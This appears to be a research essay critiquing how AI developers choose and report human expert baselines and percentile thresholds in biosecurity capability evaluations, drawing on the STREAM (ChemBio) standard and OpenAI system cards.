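OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each model on that test. One is the original score. The other counts every refusal and every "safe completion" (an answer that deliberately leaves out the dangerous part) as a success. This second score is too high as an estimate of knowledge, since a model would probably get some of those questions wrong if it tried. But it is the right score for arguing that a capability is absent, because if a model stays below the threshold even when all its refusals count as correct,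 refusals can't explain the result. The original score is the right one for arguing that the capability is present.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 and two earlier models scored below the 80% consensus "when we exclude refusals", while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra computing power on each answer, reached 81.67%. It is unclear whether OpenAI dropped the refused questions or counted them as successes. The difference could matter for GPT-5.5 Pro, which passed by less than two points.

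Another solution is to test a version of the model trained not to refuse, but this can introduce a different error. In results OpenAI published in the GPT-5 card, the standard o3 scored 58.3% on SecureBio's human pathogens test and the non-refusing version scored 46.0%. For GPT-5, the scores were 53.7% and 42.9%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for o1 and suggests that the extra training may make a model less capable. The standard models rarely refused on SecureBio's fixed question sets, so their higher scores are probably the better estimates. All four scores are well above the experts' 30.8%, but if the baseline had been 50%, both standard models would have scored above it and both non-refusing versions below it.

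### What a report should disclose about its baseline

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if the developer describes how it was made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for these descriptions and was written with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer that reports a bad test honestly can still earn full marks.

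Three of the criteria apply to human baselines. The first requires the developer to report the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited them and disclose any likely bias. The second requires a summary of the human scores. For full credit, the developer must also give a measure of uncertainty, justify its choice of summary and disclose any important differences between the experts' test and the model's. The third requires the developer to report the time and resources participants had. For full credit, the developer must also explain what motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question.

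All of this has to appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation ran the baseline and published the details elsewhere. A developer that uses SecureBio's 22.1%, for example, cannot meet the criteria by citing SecureBio's paper. The requirement puts the evidence in one place for readers who might not look up several papers to interpret a single number.

The table sets the standard's fictional example of good practice beside the description of TroubleshootingBench in the GPT-5 card.

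| What to report | Example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* | OpenAI on TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 15 | 12 |
| Qualifications | PhDs in four named fields, 4 to 28 years of experience | PhDs, fields not given |
| Recruitment | Expert network, referrals, direct contact with published researchers | Not given |
| Human score | Mean of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3% | 80th percentile of 36.4%, no interval |
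| Differences from the model's test | Everyone took the full test, in a survey form with text boxes | Not given |
| Time | 8 hours allowed, 7.5 minutes per question on average | Not given |
| Resources | Internet and modelling software, no AI assistants | Not given |
| Motivation | Hourly pay with bonuses for high scores | Not given |

The fictional developer also volunteers some weaknesses. Thirteen of its 15 experts work in the United States, and few have direct experience of weapons development. Its microbiologists averaged 71.2% on one subject and 58.3% on another, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different baseline.

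The standard came out in the same month as the GPT-5 card, so it would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not following it there. But eight months later, OpenAI described the TroubleshootingBench baseline in the GPT-5.5 card without adding any of the missing details.

Several of these requirements draw on a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites it as finding that human baselines in machine learning often rest on small samples, which make the estimates noisy. It recommends a power calculation to work out in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Testers sometimes give people a shortened test to save money, which makes their results less comparable with the model's. Some developers report that a model is "above human average" without defining whose average.

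A developer that has no human baseline can still meet the standard if it explains why and gives readers another way to interpret the score. Export controls might restrict who can see the questions, for example, or the models may already be so far ahead of experts that the comparison is no longer informative. The developer can instead ask a panel of specialists, before the test, what score would worry them, or compare the model with a stronger one already in use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that repeating this second method can let the absolute level of capability keep rising, because each new model looks acceptable beside the last.

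### What three developers reported in spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed then available. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three settled disagreements together. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that other reasonable readers might grade some items differently.

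Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met in full, but no single test came close to meeting 16. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and its account of the long threat questions met 8 of 22. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

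OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used some version of SecureBio's virology test, but only OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human score for it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers of its report could not tell whether the model scored better than an expert. The report did give labelled confidence intervals, which the other two left out, so readers could tell how precise the model's score was.

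Reed and colleagues then added published human scores to Google DeepMind's six results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original chart had given the impression of a model somewhat better than its predecessors. The comparison is not quite fair on the virology test because, as the researchers note, Gemini had to choose one answer, while the human score comes from the harder version with several right answers. The 40% human score from OpenAI's April card would have been a closer match and would have made Gemini look less impressive.

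None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues credit OpenAI for setting indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic for publishing a threshold for each test. They would like developers to also state how the results would combine to change the overall verdict.

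Three reports from one spring can't represent the industry, and the researchers' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. Other kinds of AI tests are also poorly documented. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined public results on 635 AI benchmarks of all kinds and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation their scheme calls for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could check it against a second source.

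### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have a serious reason to keep parts of these tests secret. Attackers could learn from a published question about a dangerous pathogen, and even a list of topics might show them where to look. People in the field call such details information hazards. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details", according to a passage quoted in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Reed and colleagues suggest other possible motives. Published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test, and a description of how testers got the most out of a model might help attackers or have commercial value.

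*STREAM (ChemBio)* does not require developers to publish hazardous material. A developer can black out the sensitive parts of an example question, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study with GPT-4. If it has to omit something entirely, it loses no credit as long as it shows the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report.

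The usefulness of a third party's statement about a test depends on what the third party was asked to confirm. Readers learn very little from a statement that an institute has seen the questions. It would be much more useful for the institute to confirm that the questions concern skills an attacker would need, that the baseliners had relevant experience, and that the same grader marked people and models. Readers would still have to trust the institute's judgment, but they would no longer be relying on the developer alone.

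Information hazards also justify less secrecy about baselines than about questions. The examples of hazardous information in *STREAM (ChemBio)* are details about acquiring weapons, carrying out critical parts of an attack and little-known properties of specific pathogens. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing, for example, that 12 scientists had six hours each, could search the web and earned a bonus for high scores. Some facts about the experts may need protection, particularly if they have worked on weapons for a government, but a developer can describe a group's experience without identifying anyone. These disclosures would also take little work. In the sample answers its drafters wrote for the standard, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

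## How many scores become one threshold

Twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI published a threshold of 36.4% without their individual scores. A different way of summarising those scores could have produced a much lower threshold, or a higher one.

A hypothetical example shows how much these baselines can differ. Suppose 12 experts score 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 33, 37, 41 and 48%. The mean is 27.3%, the median is 26%, and the best score is 48%. The 80th-percentile score is near 37%, but its exact value depends on the formula used. These scores aren't enough to calculate a consensus baseline, which depends on the answers each expert gave.

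Now suppose that a model scores 35% on the same test.

| Human figure | Value in the invented pool | The model's 35% is |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 26% | Above it |
| Mean | 27.3% | Above it |
| 80th percentile | 36.2% to 38.6% | Below it |
| Best score | 48% | Below it |

To argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer needs a threshold above the model's score. The 80th percentile and the best score are both above it, but the median and the mean are not. A higher threshold therefore makes it easier to declare the same model safe.

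The mean uses every score, so a single unusual one can shift it. If the top expert in the invented pool had scored 96% instead of 48%, the mean would rise by four points, while the median and the 80th percentile would stay the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of leading models, recommends a biology threshold of 41.3%, the average of the experts' error rates on two tests of laboratory protocols. A model crosses this threshold when its average error rate falls below 41.3%. Averaging across tests can hide that a model is much better than the experts on one test and much worse on the other.

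The best score is the most demanding of the four. *TasteVal*, the test of judgment in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. Different experts may set the baseline on different tasks, so over the whole test the model is compared with a composite expert who may be better than anyone in the pool. The best score also depends on how many experts the tester recruits, because adding one can raise it but never lower it.

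### Three formulas for the same percentile

The method for calculating the 80th percentile makes almost no difference in a pool of a thousand people, but it can matter in a pool of 12. Four fifths of 12 is 9.6, and statisticians have several conventions for handling the fraction. Three common ones give different thresholds for the invented pool.

| Formula | Position, counting from the lowest score | 80th percentile |
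|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 1 + 0.8 × (12 − 1) = 9.8 | 33 + 0.8 × (37 − 33) = 36.2% |
| Nearest rank | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, rounded up to 10 | 37% |
| The n + 1 rule | 0.8 × (12 + 1) = 10.4 | 37 + 0.4 × (41 − 37) = 38.6% |

A position of 9.8 means eight tenths of the way from the ninth score to the tenth. Nearest rank always returns a score that someone in the pool got, while the other two formulas usually return a value between two people's scores. All three are legitimate, but a model that scored 37.5% would pass under two of them and fail under the n + 1 rule.

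OpenAI does not state in the GPT-5 card which formula produced the 36.4%, or in the o3 and o4-mini card which formula produced the 63% on the tacit-knowledge test. Linear interpolation is the most likely candidate because it is the default in much common software.

One could try to work out the formula from the number itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become after harmful retraining, describes the expert test in more detail than the GPT-5 card does. The 12 scientists answered one question per protocol, or 52 of the 156 questions, and the models in that study answered the same 52.

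If every scientist answered all 52 questions, each right answer was worth 1.92 percentage points. Someone with 18 right scored 34.6% and someone with 19 right scored 36.5%, so nobody scored 36.4%. That rules out the nearest-rank method, which always returns a score that someone got. Linear interpolation and the n + 1 rule don't fit either. In a pool of 12, both give results in multiples of a fifth of a question, so the closest they can come to 36.4% is 36.2% or 36.5%.

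At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. Some scientists may have skipped questions, since 16 right out of 44 is 36.4%. The grader may have given partial credit. Or the figure may come from a different question set, since interpolating between scores of 56 and 57 out of 156 also gives 36.4%. These are guesses, and OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the 12 scores without names.

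### The consensus baseline

OpenAI reports a consensus baseline of 80% on the tacit-knowledge test, alongside the 80th-percentile score of 63%. Neither the o3 card nor the GPT-5 card defines "consensus", but the gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues describes it as "the modal expert multiple choice response", meaning the option that more experts chose than any other. The baseline is the share of questions on which that option matches the answer key.

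This score is usually higher than most of the individual scores, because experts who make different mistakes outvote one another's errors. Suppose five experts answer questions with two options, and each expert is right 63% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.63³ × 0.37² + 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.34 + 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.73

The group therefore scores about 73%, ten points more than any of its members would expect to score alone. A group of nine such experts would score about 79%. The whole gain comes from counting votes, not from the experts learning from each other.

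Voting can also make a group less accurate than its members. If each of the five experts were right only 40% of the time on two-option questions, the majority would be right about 32% of the time. Extra options reduce this effect because wrong answers tend to be spread among them. If 12 experts choose among four options, and five pick the right one while the other seven split three, two and two, the consensus answer is right even though most of the experts are wrong.

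Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Scientists who trained in the same laboratories may have learned the same misconceptions, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. If all the experts give identical answers, the consensus score equals the individual score. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI's consensus score of 80% was 23 points above the median expert's 57%, so the experts probably made quite different mistakes.

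Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each question on the tacit-knowledge test several times and took its most common answer. Using more answers per question did not raise its score, probably because one model's repeated attempts tend to share the same mistakes, as experts who all trained in the same laboratory might. One possible complaint about the 80% baseline is that the experts could pool their answers while the model had to work alone. This result weakens that complaint, at least for gpt-oss.

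A more serious problem is that the baseline is the score of a group of experts who vote without talking to each other, and possibly no single expert reached it. If a model scores 70%, a developer can truthfully report that it is below the expert consensus, and readers may well conclude that it is worse than an expert, even though it scored higher than about four in five of the experts.

OpenAI's GPT-5 card calls 54% the "consensus expert baseline" for the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but Wallace and colleagues, in a paper from the same month, describe the same 54% as the 80th-percentile expert accuracy. Both descriptions could be true only if the two methods happened to produce the same score. The open-ended version also has no options to count, so someone would have to decide which differently worded answers were the same before finding the most popular one.

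The second description seems more plausible, because it needs no method for grouping written answers. It would also explain why the number fell from 57% to 54% in the same card where OpenAI replaced the median with the 80th percentile on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI may have changed the statistic on both tests and left the old label on one of them. The label didn't affect the verdict on GPT-5, because every model in that card also scored below the median of 42%. It would matter for a model that scored 56%, because readers would need the correct label to know whether the model beat a strong individual or the whole group.

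### Beating the experts one at a time

SecureBio reported that o3 got 43.8% of the questions right on its virology test, about twice the experts' 22.1%, and outscored 94% of the expert virologists. Readers can easily mistake the 94%, which is a share of experts beaten, for a percentile of the pool's scores.

The two can differ because SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist only on that person's own questions. A small example with five experts shows why this differs from ranking the model's overall score among theirs.

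| Expert | Expert's score on own questions | Model's score on the same questions | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | Model |
| B | 20% | 25% | Model |
| C | 30% | 25% | Expert |
| D | 40% | 45% | Model |
| E | 50% | 55% | Model |

If the five sets are equally long, the model's overall score is 33%, which is higher than the scores of three of the five experts (60%). The 80th-percentile expert score is between 40% and 48%, depending on the formula. But when the model is compared with each expert on the set that expert answered, it outscores four of the five (80%). A developer could therefore correctly report that the model fell well short of the 80th-percentile expert, and a critic could correctly reply that it beat 80% of the experts.

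The critic's measure, the share of experts the model beats, is better here. Expert E may have scored 50% because her questions were easy, and the model did better than she did on those questions. Ranking its 33% against her 50% compares its average over all the questions with her score on a selection that may have been easier. When each expert answers a personal set of questions, a percentile of their scores partly reflects how hard each set was. Testers who tailor the questions and want an 80% threshold should require the model to outscore 80% of the experts on their own sets, which o3 would have done comfortably.

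The share of experts beaten also has a drawback, because it ignores the margin of each win or loss. Suppose another model scored 9, 19, 29, 39 and 100% on the same five sets. Its average would be 39.2%, higher than the first model's, but it would beat only one expert in five, having lost four times by a single point. The problem is worse with short question sets, where one lucky answer can decide a comparison. The average score is useful as well, to show how far ahead or behind the model was.

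When everyone answers the same questions, the two measures agree because the model has a single score that can be compared with every expert's. If the 12 scientists did all answer the same 52 questions on TroubleshootingBench, a model that scored above the 80th percentile would also have beaten at least nine of them.

### One number with several labels

The human score on the virology test is another example of how loosely developers and test makers name these statistics. SecureBio calls the 22.1% an average, while OpenAI calls it a median. Wallace and colleagues, also at OpenAI, call it an average and round it to 22%. A table of SecureBio's results in the GPT-5 card gives the human experts 22.6%.

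The figures 22.1% and 22.6% may be the median and mean of the same scores, in either order, or they may come from slightly different versions of the test. The half-point difference doesn't matter for o3, which scored about 44%. It would only matter for a model that scored almost exactly as well as the experts.

Mixed labels cause more trouble when readers compare results across tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large model that anyone can download, uses reference scores from SecureBio. The reference scores of 33% on a molecular biology test and 31% on a test about human pathogens exceed the *median* expert score. On World-Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, the reference score of 14% exceeds the *mean* expert score. For text-only virology questions, Reflection AI states only that experts scored 21.1%.

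Beam beat all four references, but the sizes of its leads are not strictly comparable. It scored 61% on the pathogens test, 30 points above the reference, and 37.9% on World-Class Biology, about 24 points above. On a test as hard as World-Class Biology, many experts may well have scored close to zero while a few did well. For example, if five people scored 0, 0, 5, 15 and 50%, their mean would be 14% but their median only 5%. If the real scores were similar, Beam's lead over the median expert would be larger on World-Class Biology than on the pathogens test.

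### Why the 80th percentile?

OpenAI has not published a reason for using the 80th percentile as the indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. The GPT-5 card introduces it without explanation, and Wallace and colleagues give none in their longer description of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify a choice like this, and this one is unusual enough to need justification. Still, there are several arguments for it.

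One reason to use the 80th percentile is that a novice looking for an adviser would want a good one rather than a typical one, and the 80th percentile is a fair way to define "good" statistically. It is also less extreme than the best score, which depends entirely on one person. In a pool of 12, the top two people could have scored much higher without changing the 80th percentile under two of the three formulas.

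Using the 80th percentile also offers some protection against weak members of the pool. If the three lowest scorers in the invented pool were excluded for working outside their speciality, the median would rise from 26% to 30%, while the 80th percentile, by linear interpolation, would rise from 36.2% to 38.6%. A tester who suspects that some baseliners were mismatched or rushed therefore has some reason to prefer a higher percentile.

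The threshold may also have been set above the median for a practical reason. By December 2024, every model that OpenAI tested had scored higher than the median expert on the tacit-knowledge test, so the median no longer helped distinguish between models. A higher bar distinguishes between some of them, but that would be a poor reason for a safety threshold. If every model passes a bar chosen for good reasons, the natural response is to investigate the models, and a developer that raises the bar instead may be postponing that investigation.

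The case for using the median starts from OpenAI's definition of High capability, which is meaningful help to a novice. The definition doesn't require the skill of someone in the top fifth of a profession. An ordinary virologist willing to answer questions at any hour would presumably be a great help to a person with only basic training. If so, a model could become dangerous at around the level of the median expert, well before it matched the 80th percentile.

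Luck is also a reason to prefer the median to the 80th percentile. Imagine 12 equally good experts, each with a 30% chance of getting any one of 52 equally hard questions right. Their scores would still differ, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 52), or about 6.4 points. The median would usually be close to 30%, but the 80th percentile would be around 35% because the experts who scored that high were lucky. A model gets no such boost when the tester averages its score over many attempts. Part of the gap between a model's score and an 80th-percentile threshold can therefore come from the experts' luck rather than their knowledge. The median also varies less than the 80th percentile when the pool of experts is small.

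The 80th percentile is the more convincing bar for arguing that a model is as good as a strong expert, but the median is safer for arguing that a model is not dangerous. A model that cannot match the median expert is less likely to be a useful adviser than one that merely falls short of the top fifth. OpenAI's indicative thresholds have to support the argument that a model is not dangerous whenever the company releases one without the safeguards that High capability requires. The 80th percentile is somewhat lenient for that purpose, and the consensus baseline is much more lenient.

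This choice can change the conclusion drawn from a test, as the tacit-knowledge results in the GPT-5 card show. According to OpenAI, every model in the comparison scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, and none scored above the consensus of 80%. All of them therefore needed a closer look under the 80th-percentile threshold, but OpenAI could have reported that they all stayed below the experts if it had used the consensus score.

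## How much the threshold depends on the pool

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI still compares the model's TroubleshootingBench score with a threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score of 12 scientists. Twelve different scientists would almost certainly have produced a different threshold, even with the same test and formula. How different depends on how many experts took the test, what kinds of experts they were, and how many questions each answered.

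If the threshold is too low, a model passes it before it is as good as a strong expert, and so looks dangerous too early. A threshold that is too high is worse for safety because the model looks dangerous too late. A small number of experts can push the threshold either way. The effect of an unsuitable mix of experts depends on who is over-represented, and having few questions per expert pushes the threshold up.

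### Twelve people are a small sample

Suppose that OpenAI could draw its experts at random from all the scientists who qualify. That population has a true 80th-percentile score, which nobody knows, and 80% of the scientists would score below it. Each expert in the pool therefore has an 80% chance of scoring below it, whatever the distribution of scores looks like. The number of experts who do so, K, follows the binomial distribution:

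P(K = k) = C(12, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹²⁻ᵏ

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of 12. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Experts who score below the true 80th percentile | Probability |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1.9% |
| 7 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 13.3% |
| 9 | 23.6% |
| 10 | 28.3% |
| 11 | 20.6% |
| All 12 | 6.9% |

The last row is 0.8¹², or 6.9%, the chance that even the best of the 12 experts scores below the true value. A 95% interval with equal tails allows only a 2.5% chance that the true value lies above its upper end, so even the best expert's score is too low to serve as that end. The tester must either assume something about the shape of the distribution or use a distribution-free interval, which makes no such assumption, and extend it to 100%.

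The best distribution-free interval available for the true 80th percentile runs from the seventh-lowest score to the highest. It misses the true value when all 12 experts score below it (6.9%) or when six or fewer do (1.9%), so it covers the true value about 91% of the time. In the invented pool used earlier to compare the percentile formulas (12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 33, 37, 41 and 48%), the interval runs from 27% to 48%. A model that scored in that range might be better or worse than the true 80th-percentile expert.

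An equal-tailed 95% interval for the 80th percentile requires at least 17 experts. The chance that every expert scores below the true 80th percentile must be at most 2.5%, and it is 2.8% with 16 experts (0.8¹⁶) and 2.3% with 17 (0.8¹⁷). Fourteen are enough if the tester accepts unequal tails. The 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA are just enough, but their interval runs from the 12th-lowest score to the highest. For the 36 virologists who took SecureBio's virology test, the interval runs from the 24th-lowest score to the 34th-lowest, so it doesn't depend on the single best person, as the ProtocolQA interval does.

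By the same arithmetic, a threshold labelled "80th percentile" can be far from the population's 80th percentile. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest of 12 expert scores, there is about one chance in four that it is below the population's 70th percentile, and about one in nine that it is above the 90th. The median can be estimated a little more reliably. The interval from the third-lowest score to the tenth covers the true median 96% of the time, so 12 people are enough for a 95% interval, although in the invented pool it is wide, running from 18% to 37%.

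In a pool of 12, each person accounts for more than 8 percentile points. Even a much larger sample can be a concern. *‘Pscore’*, a paper on a method for spotting unusual MRI measurements, lists its pilot study's sample of 48 healthy controls as a limitation because each person accounted for about 2 percentile points.

### The mix of specialists and generalists

All of this assumes a random sample of experts, which no tester has, because testers recruit through conferences, contacts and contractors. A pool can therefore be unrepresentative as well as too small, and recruiting more people through the same channels wouldn't make it representative.

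Suppose the two best people in the invented pool, who score 41% and 48%, are specialists in the exact topic. If the tester can't recruit them and uses two generalists who score 15% and 22% instead, the 80th percentile, by linear interpolation, falls from 36.2% to 29.4%. The median falls less, from 26% to 22%. A model that scores 35% on the same test is below the 80th-percentile threshold with the first pool and well above it with the second.

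A model will look dangerous too early if the pool has too many generalists, and too late if it has too many specialists. The tester can judge how many is too many only after deciding whom the pool should represent. If the threshold is meant to represent the adviser a novice would want, the pool with more specialists is more suitable.

The best-documented real case comes from law. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, placing it at about the 90th percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) argues that this percentile was inflated. The score is close to the 90th percentile among people who took the February exam in Illinois, but many of them were retaking it after failing in July. In a recent July group, the same score was below the 69th percentile. Martínez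 estimates that it would be at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile in the July group and about the 15th among those who passed. A threshold of 298 could therefore be demanding or roughly average, depending on whose scores the tester uses.

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for scientists. In a LessWrong post, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on many benchmarks, including scores from two expert pools on the "diamond" questions of GPQA, the general science test. Specialists recruited by the test's makers scored 81.2%, and PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. This suggests that the expert score of about 70% often cited for GPQA comes from OpenAI's pool.

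The gap of 11.5 points probably overstates the difference between the two pools. GPQA chose its diamond questions partly because its own experts had answered them correctly and most non-specialists had not, which inflates the first score. The same selection lowers the score of people with or working towards PhDs in *other* fields, who got 21.9%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Still, selection is unlikely to explain all of the nearly 60-point gap between specialists and other scientists, and a pool that mixed the two groups could have an 80th percentile almost anywhere between their scores.

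### Short tests push up the top scores

In the earlier example of 12 equally good experts, luck alone lifted the 80th percentile about five points above the median. Real experts also differ in skill, but luck still raises the measured 80th percentile above the true one, and the error is larger on shorter tests.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that experts' true skill, meaning the share of all possible questions of this kind they could answer, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so an expert at the 80th percentile of true skill would score 28 + 0.84 × 8, or 34.7%.

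If each expert answers 30 equally hard questions, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 8.1 points, about as large as the real differences between the experts. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(8² + 8.1²), or about 11.4 points. The measured 80th percentile is then 28 + 0.84 × 11.4, or about 38%, which is three points too high.

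| Questions per expert | Standard deviation from luck | Measured 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.1 points | 37.6% |
| 52 | 6.1 points | 36.5% |
| 156 | 3.5 points | 35.4% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 34.7% |

Recruiting more experts would not remove this bias. If a thousand scientists answered 30 questions each, the estimate of 38% would be very precise but still off by the same three points. A second test would reveal the error, because someone who scored 38% on the first 30 questions would average about 33% on another 30. About half of her lead over the mean was luck.

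Three of OpenAI's tests have enough published numbers to show how much the experts' scores varied. The Astra card shows that the 54% on ProtocolQA is the 80th percentile, though earlier cards called it a consensus score.

| Test | Experts | Middle of the pool | Upper score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 42% (median) | 54% (80th percentile) | 12 points |
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 22.1% (mean) | 30.8% (78th percentile) | 8.7 points |
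| Tacit knowledge | Not given | 57% (median) | 63% (80th percentile) | 6 points |

OpenAI rounds the 30.8% to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The GPT-5 card also gives 30.8% as the experts' score on a different SecureBio test, on human pathogens. This is either a coincidence or a copying error.

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions. If every expert in its pool were equally good, with a 57% chance of getting any question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 6.4 points and put the 80th-percentile expert 5.4 points above the median. The actual gap is 6 points. The published figures are therefore compatible with a pool in which the 80th-percentile expert was hardly better than the others and scored higher mostly by luck.

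This calculation overstates the role of luck. Real questions differ in difficulty, and luck matters less when everyone gets the same very easy and very hard ones, so some of the 6 points probably reflect skill. On ProtocolQA, luck would account for a gap of about 4 points, not 12, if each scientist answered all 108 questions. However, OpenAI does not state how many questions each of the 19 scientists answered. If it was only 20 or so, luck could explain most of that gap too.

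This error raises the threshold, so models look dangerous later than they should. Having too many generalists in the pool lowers the threshold, which can partly cancel the error, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size.

### What the printed intervals leave out

The 95% confidence intervals described in the GPT-5 card reflect variation in the model's attempts, not uncertainty about the expert threshold. OpenAI calculates them with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result could vary by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand. The model attempts each question several times. The bootstrap draws a new set of attempts for each question at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the overall score. After many rounds, the middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

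This interval covers how much the score would change if the model retook the same questions, but not how much it would change with different questions. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the method can make intervals too narrow, especially for questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right.

In an extreme case, the bootstrap interval can have zero width. Suppose a model always solves the same 62 of TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions and always fails the other 94, for a score of about 40%. Every round of the bootstrap then gives the same score. But if those 156 questions are a sample of the troubleshooting problems that scientists could have written, the score has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval would extend nearly 8 points either side.

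SecureBio's results in the same card have a similar limitation. OpenAI reports GPT-5's score on the virology test as 41.4 ± 1.7%, where 1.7 is the standard deviation over ten runs. Variation between runs therefore makes the average uncertain by only about half a point. The uncertainty from the choice of the 322 questions is about five times as large.

None of these intervals covers the experts. The 36.4% is a single number with no interval, so a reader who compares it with a model's error bar has seen the uncertainty of one side only. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the 80th percentile is roughly:

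1.43 × (standard deviation of the scores) ÷ √(number of experts)

If the 12 scientists' scores varied as much as those in the invented pool, which have a standard deviation of 10.9 points, the threshold's standard error would be about 4.5 points. A model that scored 40% would be 3.6 points above the threshold, which is less than one standard error, so we would learn very little from the comparison about whether the model is really better than four in five experts. A model that scored 60% would be far above the threshold.

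Publishers of psychological tests are used to reporting uncertainty intervals for human norms. For example, *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator* gives an interval with every percentile rank, partly to remind clinicians that "all normative data are fallible". OpenAI could add intervals to its thresholds in a line of text, even if they would be very wide.

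### Larger and better-balanced pools

More experts would make the estimate more precise, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of 10.9 points, estimating the 80th percentile to within 4 points either way takes about 60 experts, and to within 2 points about 230. At $200 an hour for up to eight hours, as in the fictional example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 12 experts would cost up to $19,200 before bonuses, and 230 would cost up to $368,000. A large AI company could easily pay this. Finding 230 qualified virologists willing to sit a test for a day would be harder, and each additional person who sees the questions slightly raises the risk of a leak.

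Samples of this size are normal in medicine and psychology. *A Large, Diverse, Urban Cardiovascular Health e-Cohort in Childhood and Adolescence* planned for 400 children at each age to estimate the median and two lower percentiles, and noted that percentiles nearer the end of the distribution need larger samples. *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* simulated the norming of tests such as intelligence tests and found that about 1,000 people gave reasonable precision and 2,000 only slightly more. These norms have to hold across ages, which takes more people, and psychologists use them to make decisions about individuals. An expert baseline can be less precise and still be useful, but that doesn't mean a sample of 12 is enough.

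A tester who can't decide in advance how many people to recruit can recruit in waves and stop when the baseline stabilizes. *PICon* (2026), a test of how consistently AI systems play a fictional person, did this with a pool that grew from 20 people to 30, 41, 53 and finally 63. The researchers found no significant difference between each enlarged pool and the previous one. Recruiting in waves is sensible, but this check is weak because most of the people in each pool were also in the one before, so the averages could hardly have moved far. The check also compares averages, and an 80th percentile needs more participants to stabilize. Participants recruited one another, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits whom the pool represents.

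A tester can prevent a lopsided pool by stratifying it, which means deciding each group's share beforehand and recruiting to fill it. Suppose that a quarter of the relevant scientists are specialists. A random pool of 12 would have three specialists on average, but about one such pool in six would have at most one, and about one in six would have five or more. Fixing the number at three removes this source of variation. If the tester can recruit only two specialists, she can give each more weight when calculating the percentile.

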